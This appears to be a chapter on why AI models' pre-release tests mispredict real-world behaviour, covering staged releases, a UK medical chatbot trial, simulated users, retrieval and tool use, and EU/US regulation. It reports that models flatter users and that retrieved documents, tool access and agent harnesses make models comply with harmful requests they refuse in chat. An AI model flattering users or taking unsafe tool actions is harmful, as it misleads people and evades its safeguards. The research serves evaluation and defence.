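In a *staged release*, a company gives an update to a small share of users first, then expands it if nothing goes wrong. This can reveal problems too rare for a test suite to catch. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so a release to 1% of them would have reached about 5 million people. A problem affecting one user in 100,000 would affect about 50 of those people, but a test with 1,000 users would probably miss it.

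But the company has to monitor for the right problem. OpenAI's A/B test was already a small release, but flattery counted as success under its metrics. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three deaths. An update that lasted a few days can't explain all of those cases, but monitoring ratings and daily use would miss this kind of harm.

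Some problems also take months to develop, so a few days without incident don't prove that an update is safe. A staged release exposes people to the risk, which makes it unsuitable as the first test of whether a model can help build a weapon.

The size of a change is a poor guide to how much testing it needs, since one line in a prompt affected Claude Code. A sensible rule would be to run a short test suite after every change to the weights, instructions or tools, and compare the results with a fixed standard as well as the previous version. A new training signal, new access to outside systems or an unexplained change in the suite's results should trigger fuller testing of the risks it could affect. Expert testers' concerns should too, even if nobody can yet quantify them.

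### What company policies require

Company policies for severe risks set a higher bar for retesting. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires dangerous-capability tests for every frontier model the company plans to release. An update needs these tests only if it has a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address. Such updates can include those with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but a company may not discover an unexpected increase unless it tests for one.

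The framework also covers significant changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. If a model is below the High level, versions that OpenAI itself fine-tunes or compresses from it ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. This exemption makes sense for dangerous knowledge, which compression is unlikely to add, but it is less reassuring about refusals, which fine-tuning and compression can weaken without making the model more capable.

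The GPT-4o update would probably not have triggered these tests. The framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and flattery is a matter for ordinary product testing.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has broader triggers for models covered by the EU's AI Act. OpenAI will update its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its basis for accepting the risks no longer holds. Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. The triggers therefore cover cases where risk rises while the model's weights stay the same.

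For its most capable models, OpenAI will also consider every six months whether the report needs an update. It can skip the update if capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. OpenAI wrote only that it "may" run the framework's "lighter-touch" tests when it releases an updated model. These rules may change, since OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its safety rules (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)).

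Other companies combine testing at release with periodic reviews or monitoring. Besides its system cards, Anthropic expects to publish a broader Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests, in its industry-wide recommendations, that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so each release wouldn't need its own. This would save work, but someone would still have to check that each new model belonged in the category. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) describes watching Grok's public conversations on X and responding rapidly to risks.

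Anthropic's new rule for Claude Code has the lowest threshold of these policies for requiring new tests. Every change to its system prompt now requires a broad suite of tests for each model, and changes that might reduce the model's ability also go through a waiting period and a gradual release. Anthropic adopted the rule after customers complained about code quality, but the same requirements would make equal sense for changes that might affect safety.

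## A medical trial in which capable models did not help their users

Users can get much worse results from a model than its testers did, even if nobody changes the model after testing. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, where many people already rely on chatbots. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for medical chatbots, cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

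*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether chatbots help people make that decision. The trial ran between August and October 2024 with 1,298 adults in the UK. The researchers registered its design and analysis plan in advance.

### The trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill in everyday life. They revised each one until they agreed which of five options was right: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions relevant to each scenario. The conditions ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain.

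The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each talked to a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3, or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the medical conditions that led them to choose it.

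On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of attempts and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which means it named one somewhat less than half the time.

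The real loss was probably smaller than the fall from 94.9% to under 34.5%, because the scoring favored longer answers. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses carried no penalty. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, while the models suggested 2.21 per conversation.

Comparing how often people and models chose the right course of action is fairer because everyone had to pick one of five options. Users scored at least 12 percentage points lower on average than the models did alone, but the models weren't very good at this task either. Llama 3 alone chose correctly only 48.8% of the time, and its users did not do significantly worse.

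### Where the right answers got lost

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one afterwards | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Relevant conditions came up less often when participants talked with a model than when the model was given the whole scenario, and participants' answers omitted many of those that did come up. To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario.

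In 16 of the 30 conversations, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Others asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could usefully answer. One person seems to have withheld information on purpose to check the model's suggestions against it.

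Deciding what to tell a chatbot takes effort. In the interviews for *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), participants described trying to remember what doctors usually ask, such as when a symptom began and how bad it felt, and using those questions as a checklist.

The models made mistakes too. In two cases, a model focused on a single term that was not central to the scenario, in one case "Saudi Arabia". In two others, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In the most serious example, two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

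Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. Only 34.0% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 38.7% of those participants finally listed, so participants chose only slightly better than chance. Users ignoring good advice is only part of the explanation, since about two-thirds of the suggested conditions were wrong.

A simple calculation shows how these losses combine. The numbers are illustrative: a user conveys the important facts with probability 0.6, the model then gives a correct answer with probability 0.95, and the user acts on it with probability 0.6. The chance that all three happen is

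0.6 × 0.95 × 0.6 ≈ 0.34.

The trial's figures suggest a slightly different split. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations. If they would have mentioned one 95% of the time when given all the facts, and never otherwise, then users gave them enough information in about 72% of conversations. When the model did mention a relevant condition, users included one in their answers at most about half the time. Multiplying 0.72, 0.95 and 0.5 also gives 0.34.

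In the illustrative version, perfecting the model's medical knowledge would raise the final result only from 34% to 36%. If users conveyed the facts 90% of the time instead of 60%, the result would rise to 51%. A better model could still help a lot, but mostly by asking better questions or making its main recommendation clearer.

### Why exam scores did not predict the results

Companies often support claims about a model's medical ability with its scores on licensing exam questions. From MedQA, the most widely used set of these questions, Bean and colleagues selected 236 that mentioned conditions relevant to their scenarios. For each scenario, they compared each model's score on the related questions with the results of the people who had used that model.

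In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than the participants' success rate at naming conditions. In 26 of them, it was also higher than their success rate at choosing an action. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with users' results, so a developer couldn't have corrected for the difference by subtracting a fixed amount from the exam score.

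Some of the exam scores are imprecise, because only six questions matched the tinnitus scenario and ten matched the haemorrhage. This imprecision could hide a weak correlation, but it can't explain why the exam scores were almost always higher.

An exam question supplies the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers, so it measures roughly the middle number in the calculation, the chance that a model with the facts answers correctly. Salisbury (2026), in *AI medical chatbots*, compared the problem to drugs that work in a test tube but not in a patient.

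### Simulated patients

Tests with people are slow, so developers often have a second model play the user. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with GPT-4o playing a patient who had no medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations and chose the right action in 57.3%, almost the same as the 56.3% that the models achieved alone.

The simulated patients were also too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did. If one scenario's success rate was 10 points higher than another's in the simulation, it was only 2 to 3 points higher among real people. The simulation had no predictive value for naming conditions.

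Newer simulators have similar faults, at least in customer service. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 airline and shopping problems to an assistant built on GPT-5.2. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

The simulators made the assistant's job easier. They tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers at the start, where a person might just ask for help with a return. They were also more polite and less likely to complain when something went wrong. When the researchers instructed one simulator to behave more like a person, some of its habits became more realistic, but it resembled people less overall. The people in this study were also playing assigned roles, so real customers might differ even more from the simulators.

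*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a Chinese trial that allows a direct comparison between simulated patients and real people. The team made short video lessons on how to talk to its chatbot. The lessons raised a score for awareness of one's health needs by 1.25 points with simulated patients, but by only 0.61 points with 2,113 real people. The team had refined the chatbot between the two tests, so the use of simulated patients may not explain the whole difference.

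Simulated users are still useful for finding faults early. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests of medical chatbots for Kenya, South Africa and India, using simulated patients based on real conversations. The developers fixed unsafe behaviour by changing the chatbots' instructions and the software that routes messages. They concluded that simulation reduces but does not eliminate the failures that reach real users, and that developers should recheck the fixes after every update to the underlying model.

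A failure with a simulated patient is therefore more informative than a success. If a chatbot can't help a simulated patient who cooperates and describes every symptom, it will probably do no better with a real one.

### Newer models and real symptoms

The three models in the British trial are now old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but were unsure whether the people using them would do better. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) used a different set of questions, about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended exactly the right level of care 77.3% of the time, and Grok 4.1 did so 63.3% of the time. This suggests that choosing a course of action is still harder for models than passing exams.

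A finished medical product can also do badly when tested without real users. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave written cases to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service. The service recommended care that was not urgent enough in about 52% of the emergencies.

The format of that test may have made the product look worse than it is. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that people don't write to chatbots in the style of an exam. Five newer models were 6.4 points more accurate when researchers rewrote cases as natural messages. So a test without real users can also underestimate a model, although a message written by a researcher may still include relevant facts that a patient wouldn't think to mention.

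The British participants weren't ill, and it isn't obvious which way this biased the results. They were given a written description of symptoms, while a real patient would have to describe their own symptoms alone, possibly while frightened or in pain. But they couldn't answer a question about a symptom the description left out, and they had less reason to persist than someone worried about their own health.

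The scenarios probably favoured the control group because most covered common conditions, which people may already know about or can easily look up on a good health website. A chatbot might help more with a rare disease, or in a country without a public health service that publishes reliable advice.

Another trial also found little difference between a chatbot and a search engine. *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation* (Simmich, 2025) reports on 97 Australians who used either Microsoft Copilot or Google to find health services and check who could claim benefits. Copilot users scored 68.2% on average and Google users 65.9%, and Copilot had a clear advantage on only two of eight tasks. Copilot users did much better at naming the service that handles applications for aged care (84% compared with 58%). The tasks did not require users to describe symptoms, so they had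 less information to leave out.

### Trials that found benefits

Google ran a larger trial with people preparing for real medical appointments. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of chatbot, both using Gemini 2.5 Flash. One had a minimal system prompt, and the other had detailed instructions to ask about the patient's situation, explain what to expect, suggest questions for the doctor and write a summary.

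In a survey afterwards, 73.8% of respondents who had used the structured chatbot felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of those who had used the plain one. Doctors who did not know which chatbot was involved rated 67.2% of the structured chatbot's conversations as comprehensive, compared with 50.6% of the plain chatbot's.

The weights were identical, so the difference came from the instructions. No test of Gemini 2.5 Flash alone could have predicted both results. The structured chatbot also addressed the first loss in the British trial by asking for the facts instead of waiting for the patient to volunteer them.

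But this trial measured something easier than choosing the right level of care. A patient can feel well prepared and still have misunderstood the problem. The doctors' ratings did not significantly correlate with the patients'. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial can't show that either version was better than a web search. Participation also fell steeply. The researchers randomised 5,960 people but analysed conversations from only 802, and they had survey answers for 460 of the 866 conversations.

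The Chinese trial also did not compare the chatbot with ordinary care. Li and colleagues had wanted to do so, but there were too few doctors, and those available were reluctant to have their consultations recorded. The trial's video lessons, each no longer than 30 seconds, helped people use the chatbot, and people over 40 gained about twice as much as younger people.

Rajkomar (2026), a researcher at Apple, argues that clinicians can recognise an implausible answer and weigh it against what they know, while consumers often can't tell a confident mistake from good advice. If so, the gap between how well a model performs alone and how well people perform with its help should be smaller for users with medical training.

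Trials of this kind have had mixed results. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students who used a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without one. The largest gain was on a rare disease of the blood vessels, which 85.3% of the students with a model identified and none of the others did. Unlike the British trial, this one had users with medical training. Its cases were also harder, so a model had more room to help.

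Qualified doctors gained less. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reviews two randomised trials of GPT-4. In the first, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases and scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients. Using the model raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case.

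These physicians and students all worked on written cases, whereas *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial in Kenya, followed real patients. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without a model's assistance. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the unassisted group. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the uncertainty interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

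Results from written tests had looked much better. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), experienced Kenyan doctors graded answers to 507 cases without knowing who had written each answer. They rated five models above human clinicians in 9 of 11 areas. On following medical guidelines, for example, the clinicians averaged 2.86 out of 5 and the models between 4.25 and 4.72. The clinicians wrote their answers by hand in a workshop, and more than half of them had less than a year's experience.

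The two Kenyan studies are consistent with each other. Most patients in primary care recover even without excellent advice, so better answers may prevent few failures. The trial was also too small to rule out a useful benefit. It had about 4,700 patients in each group and would have needed about 10,800 to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in failures from 2.0% to 1.5%.

### The cost of testing with people

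Bean and colleagues recommend that developers test medical chatbots with a diverse group of real users before releasing them. The British trial suggests that a company could afford this. The researchers paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for all 1,298, and collected the data in under eight weeks. The scenarios took seven doctors to write, but a company could reuse them if it kept them out of its training data.

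Eight weeks is still too long to wait after every change to a prompt. Zhou and colleagues suggest running every task with simulated users and a smaller mix of easy and hard tasks with people, to check whether the main conclusions hold. For a medical chatbot, the tasks run with people should include emergencies that patients are likely to describe badly.

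## Adding documents and tools to a model that passed its tests

The British medical trial changed only who was using the models. Most applications also give the model a company's documents or connect it to other software. These additions can make the model much more likely to help with harmful requests, even though its weights stay the same.

### How retrieval works

A model's training doesn't cover a hospital's current visiting rules or a bank's internal procedures. *Retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, supplies this kind of information without further training:

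1. The builder splits the documents into short passages and indexes them.
2. When a user asks a question, a search program called a retriever picks the few most relevant passages.
3. The application combines an instruction (such as "use only these documents"), the passages and the question into one prompt.
4. The model answers that prompt.

A model given documents and tools receives a longer prompt than it would as a plain chatbot, and usually different instructions. Either difference could affect whether it refuses a harmful request.

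### Safe documents and unsafe answers

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested whether models are safer when they answer from vetted documents than when they answer from memory. They gave 11 models 5,592 harmful questions. For each question, a retriever found the five most relevant paragraphs among about 20 million from English Wikipedia. An automated judge, Llama Guard 2, then classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

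Eight of the 11 models gave markedly more unsafe answers with retrieval. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for five of the 11. The last column is the average of the two before it, weighted by the 94.7% of retrieved sets that were safe and the 5.3% that contained at least one unsafe paragraph.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents | All questions with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
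| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% | 38.8% |

Unsafe documents made unsafe answers much more likely, but they were too rare to explain most of the increase. If Llama-3-8B had still answered unsafely only 0.3% of the time when the documents were safe, its overall rate of unsafe answers would have been about 2% instead of 9.2%.

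The researchers read some of the unsafe answers that the model had based on safe documents. In some, the model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as turning a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In others, it added harmful details from its own knowledge, despite the instruction to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that summarising sources is too unlike the situations in which models learn to refuse.

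Gemma's apparent safety is misleading because it often failed to find information in the documents. On harmless questions whose answers were there, it was right only 42.5% of the time and refused 22.2%. Zephyr barely changed because it was already very unsafe.

A follow-up partly contradicts the finding about safe documents. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) sent 346 harmful questions to five open models and chose the documents themselves instead of using a retriever. Each model answered every question four times: with no documents, with one that contained the answer, with related documents that didn't, and with random ones.

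All five models were least safe when a document contained the answer. When the documents were related but didn't contain the answer, three models were about as safe as with no documents, or safer. A fourth was slightly less safe, and only Qwen-2.5-7B was clearly less safe.

Random documents produced the safest answers. All three conditions with documents included the same instruction to use only the documents, so this result suggests that neither that instruction nor a longer prompt is enough to cause the problem.

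The effect of harmless documents therefore seems to depend heavily on the model. Documents that contain a harmful answer are more consistently dangerous, and they needn't look suspicious, since the ones tested all came from Wikipedia. Llama-3.1-8B gave the requested harmful information 6.4% of the time without documents and 41.3% of the time when a document contained it. The questions were written to have answers in Wikipedia, so the higher figure isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use. But legitimate documents might well contain harmful information, such as dangerous doses in a hospital's pharmacy manual.

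Many of the refusals with random documents were simply statements that the documents didn't contain the answer. An application that refuses for this reason could start answering as soon as someone adds the right document, so a builder should repeat the safety tests when the collection changes.

### The same model as a chatbot and as an agent

An *agent* is a model that can act through tools. The model writes a structured request, or *tool call*, and the software around it carries it out. Safety training and testing have mostly focused on what models write to users, which may not determine what they do with tools.

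In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared five open models as plain chatbots and as models with tools that could, for example, change a student's grade or retrieve a patient's record. They wrote matching requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, with one version for each role. A program checked the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data.

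| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those refused requests that led to an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but once they had tools, Qwen was more than twice as likely as Llama to go ahead with a request it had refused in chat. Command R's low figure is limited evidence of safety, because the model called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests and all of those calls were unsafe.

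The requests in the tool version also named particular tools, so some of the difference may come from the wording. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) tested the steps separately on eight open models. Just making the tools visible, while telling the model to reply in ordinary prose, lowered the refusal rate of all eight.

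Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1% of harmful requests in chat, 39.5% when it could see the tools and 9.6% when told to use them. Gemma-4-12B refused almost as many in chat, 93.5%, but still refused 78.0% when told to use the tools. The researchers used an automated judge for chat but looked for the relevant tool calls in the other conditions, and this difference in scoring may account for part of the drop.

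Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found in *Before Retrieval Begins* that training models to refuse in text also reduced harmful tool calls in models that still used tools for harmless requests. But in their tests of seven open models, a written refusal accompanied 33.6% of the harmful calls. A tester who read only the text would have counted those as refusals.

Commercial models can also rank differently on text safety and tool-call safety. *RAIL Guard* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3 produced unsafe text less often than GPT-5.2 (9.4% compared with 17.0%) but made unsafe tool calls about twice as often (16.8% compared with 8.0%). A builder who chose between them by their text scores would have picked the less safe agent.

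The harness a model runs in can also affect how often it gives harmful answers. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent the same 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, alone and inside five harnesses built for scientific research. They tried each request three times and counted it as a failure if any answer was harmful. GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of requests alone and on 2% to 72% inside a harness, depending on the harness.

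The harness that raised GPT-5.2's rate to 72% also raised GPT-5.5's by 46 points and GPT-5.6-Luna's by 18, but didn't raise GPT-6-Luna's. Newer models may therefore be more robust to added documents and tools, at least when the user simply asks. GPT-6-Luna's rate still rose in all five harnesses when the researchers used an automated attacker that adapted to its answers.

Even a test of an agent may not give a builder a usable rate of harmful compliance. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, complied with harmful requests in 0.9% of cases when it continued from a fixed, pre-written point in a task, and in 47.0% when another model interacted with it.

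### Two applications with the same test score

Suppose two companies build on the same model, which gives harmful responses to 1% of unsafe requests. One company makes an assistant that helps its engineers search equipment manuals. The other is a bank whose agent talks to customers and can move money. A rough estimate of the monthly cost of harmful responses is

messages × share that are unsafe requests × harmful-response rate × average cost of a harmful response.

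All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Manual search | Bank agent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a month | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share that are unsafe requests | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Harmful-response rate | 1% | 1% |
| Average cost of a harmful response | £50 | £1,000 |
| Expected harmful responses a month | 0.01 | 20 |
| Expected cost a month | 50p | £20,000 |

The bank's expected cost is 40,000 times as high. It has 100 times the traffic, 20 times the exposure to unsafe requests, and 20 times the cost per harmful response because its agent can act. Per message, its expected cost is 400 times as high.

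A model with half the harmful-response rate would save the bank £10,000 a month and the other company 25p. The bank could save more by keeping the same model and requiring staff to approve large transfers. If this cut the average cost of a harmful response to £100, the bank's expected cost would fall to £2,000 a month.

The two applications probably wouldn't both stay at 1% in practice. If access to tools raised the bank agent's rate to 10%, its expected cost would be £200,000 a month. The formula also leaves out harm from safe answers that users misunderstand, as some did in the medical trial. And because expected cost is an average, it doesn't show whether there is a small chance of a very large loss.

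### Testing the whole application

A builder can measure the harmful-response rate directly by testing the finished application. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how Singapore's Government Technology Agency did this with its own chatbots. The builder decides which harms matter for the application and writes prompts to test for each. A program sends the prompts to the whole system, including its retrieval, instructions and filters, and the builder scores only the system's responses.

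The agency chose three categories of harm: undesirable content, specialised advice and political content. A general safety benchmark might ignore political content, but a government chatbot that seems to favour a party could damage trust in the civil service. Some tests apply only to certain applications. For example, a chatbot that teaches biology has to discuss medical subjects, so the agency would not give it the tests for medical advice.

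General-purpose judges can miss failures like these. Goh and colleagues give the example of a refund chatbot that replies kindly and safely to a message about self-harm. A standard safety classifier would probably pass the reply, even if the company had decided the bot shouldn't handle the subject at all.

In the agency's internal pilot, the team tested two public-facing chatbots before launch. It used 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones, made by applying adversarial templates to the basic set. The chatbots gave notably different responses because their configurations and contexts differed. The team says the tests revealed risks early enough for developers to address them before release, but it did not publish the scores, so outsiders can't tell how serious the problems were or how well the fixes worked.

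Goh and colleagues don't recommend a universal pass mark. They point out that an application with a poor score may still be safe enough to release if, for example, users have to log in. In the formula, a login may reduce the share of unsafe requests without changing the harmful-response rate. Goh and colleagues also advise testing usefulness separately.

AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a Singapore pilot, launched in February 2025, that paired organisations using generative AI with specialist testing firms and produced 17 case studies. Each application had to be in use or intended for use. The testers had to come from outside the organisation that built or ran the application, and they had to test the application itself, not just its underlying model.

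The foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's media and technology regulator, published the results in May 2025. MLex's *Singapore publishes testing report, starter kit for generative AI apps* (2025) notes that the regulator used the results to write a voluntary guide for developers.

One main finding was that risks often depend on the industry, use, culture, language and organisation. TechNode Global reported that participants struggled to narrow these risks down to specific tests. Singapore's Economic Development Board reported that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results.

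This kind of testing is expensive, especially for small companies, because it takes experts' time. In AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?*, Nicolas Miailhe of the testing firm PRISM Eval complained of "too much headache over the cost and complexity" for organisations without deep expertise or large security budgets.

Some useful application tests require far fewer resources. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested two small models on three tasks, with 30 cases per task and five versions of the prompt. Stricter instructions about the output format helped both models extract structured data. But with generic rules added to the user prompt, Qwen 2.5's score for answering from documents with proper citations fell from 26 out of 30 to 9.

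That was the largest decline in the study, and the 30 cases were variations on a smaller handwritten set, so we can't tell much from it about how often generic advice causes such a large decline. Still, even a test this small makes a drop of 17 cases easy to notice.

Prompt wording can also affect safety, as Grok's extra instructions did. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six commercial models as agents with prompts that were neutral, added safety reminders, or encouraged tool use. Across these prompts, the share of runs without a forbidden tool call varied by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and 57 for the most sensitive.

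### What a model's score can tell a builder

The choice of model still matters. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) compared 20 commercial models on ten safety policies, using 226 prompts. The average share of safe answers ranged from 52.4% for Cohere's Command R to 86.2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, so Command R gave unsafe answers about 3.4 times as often. If that ratio held in the bank's application, the expected cost would also be about 3.4 times as high.

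Contreras found no statistically significant difference between any two models after correcting for multiple comparisons. But that analysis treated the large differences between subjects as noise, even though every model was tested on the same ten subjects. When those differences are removed using the published statistics, the best and worst models are about six standard errors apart. The top six, which scored between 83.1% and 86.2%, are still too close to separate.

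Contreras's company makes the tool that wrote the prompts and scored the answers, so it has an interest in showing that models need testing. But a person who checked 226 answers without seeing the tool's scores agreed with 93% of those scores.

For a company building an application, the results by subject may be more useful than the overall ranking. Models averaged 95.7% on misinformation but 24.3% on privacy and impersonation, where the best model scored 45.5%. The low scores partly reflect a strict policy, which prohibits writing anything falsely attributed to a real person, even as satire. Still, a company whose application handles personal data would know to test that subject carefully, whichever model it chose.

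Large differences between models also tend to remain when documents are added. In An and colleagues' study, the 11 models' rankings with and without retrieval had a correlation of about 0.83. Small differences are much less informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3-8B both gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without documents, but with retrieval Llama's rate was about nine times Claude's.

A builder can therefore use published scores to rule out clearly unsafe models and identify weak subjects, but not to choose between the best models or predict how often the application will fail. To do either, the builder has to test the remaining candidates inside the application. Lee and colleagues recommend also testing each model by itself on the same requests, which helps distinguish a weakness in the model from one the application introduced.

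## How EU, California and New York law treat modified models and applications

A hospital that fine-tunes a model, or a bank that connects one to its payment system, mostly decides for itself how to test the result. The EU, California and New York each require some testing or disclosure, but mainly from the companies that train the largest models.

Two of the three laws are in force in early December 2026. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. For models put on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

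New York weakened its law after lawmakers first passed it in June 2025. The original bill would have forbidden a company to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new text, New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, drops the ban and closely follows California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025).

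The most useful document on EU law is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with the strictest duties | Those with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
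| Who must assess severe risks | The model's provider | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California |
| Who chooses the tests | The developer, within general standards; the EU's AI Office can also run its own | The developer | The developer |
| Who sees the results | The AI Office | The public, in summary | The public, in summary |
| When a change matters | Continuously for the developer; above a third of the original compute for a customer | When the developer considers the model "substantially modified" | Same as California |
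| Who answers for an application | The company that provides it, under separate rules | Not covered | Not covered |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### Who chooses the tests and who sees the results

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing. The article doesn't list the tests. A code of practice adds some detail, and its safety chapter generally calls for independent outsiders to evaluate the model too.

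Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the legal duties it covers apply either way. A company that doesn't sign must find another way to show the AI Office, part of the European Commission, that it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission has promised some leniency because outside evaluators are still developing their methods and may use inconsistent ones.

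Neither American law specifies a test, a passing score or a minimum amount of outside testing. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, and then follow it. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and report how involved outside evaluators were. It can publish this information in a system card. Developers with less revenue need only publish basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses.

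This still affects a company that releases a model first and reports on it later, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under SB 53, letting outsiders use a model counts as deploying it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could argue that an "experimental" release is an evaluation, but that argument would be hard to defend for a product open to the general public.

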